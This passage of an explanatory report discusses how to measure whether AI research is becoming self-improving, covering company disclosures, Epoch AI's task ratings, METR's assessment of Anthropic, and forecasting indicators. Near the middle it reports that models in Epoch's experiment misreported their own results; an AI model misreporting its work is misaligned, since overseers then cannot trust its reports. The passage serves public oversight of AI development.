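Outsiders can follow most of these measures only if companies report them. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. In November it again proposed that companies publish indicators, but gave no date for its next update. Voluntary reports also let a company choose which figures to publish and change how it calculates them. For example, OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October.

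Epoch AI's proposal would make reports easier to compare. It divides AI research into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results, and into more than 60 tasks. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. OpenAI used these categories to sort its agents' work in September. The ratings are subjective, and averaging them would run into the weak-link problem. If one task stayed at 0 while all the others reached 5, the people doing that task could still limit the pace of research. The lowest ratings, and how fast they rise, would be more informative than the average.

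Outside assessors can examine information that a company would rather not publish. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to disclose whether important findings depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Letting a regulator read the full version would solve part of this problem without giving competitors the details. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI.

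If a published indicator led to restrictions, companies would have a reason to keep it low. Tests that outsiders design and change each year are harder to influence than a company's own success rates. Outsiders also need the raw results, because the models in Epoch's experiment misreported their own results.

### Which readings should change a forecast

The most useful readings are those that would differ between a one-off boost to research and a loop that sustains itself.

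| What to watch | After a one-off boost | In a self-sustaining loop | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains, with other inputs growing as before | Falls back over a year or two | Keeps rising | About twice the old pace at Anthropic |
| New methods that AI finds without having seen them | Stay well below human results | Match human results | 15% of the human gain |
| Human help on long research tasks | Stays common | Becomes rare | Over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks |
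| Productivity in the whole economy | Little change | Little change at first | No clear break |

The first reading alone should have made most people think a takeoff through software research more likely. It is hard to explain away entirely, since even the estimate that includes all developers shows an acceleration. But progress can be twice as fast while the automated share of AI research is still well below the threshold, and the second and third readings suggest that people remain essential to the work.

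If the pace of progress at Anthropic were still rising in late 2027, and AI had matched several human inventions it had not seen, it would be more likely than not that the loop was sustaining itself, even if productivity statistics showed nothing unusual. If progress had instead fallen back to 1.4 times the old pace while spending on computing kept growing, a one-off boost would be the better explanation. If a chip shortage had slowed progress, the slowdown would be harder to interpret, because it could hide a strong loop that would resume once supply caught up.
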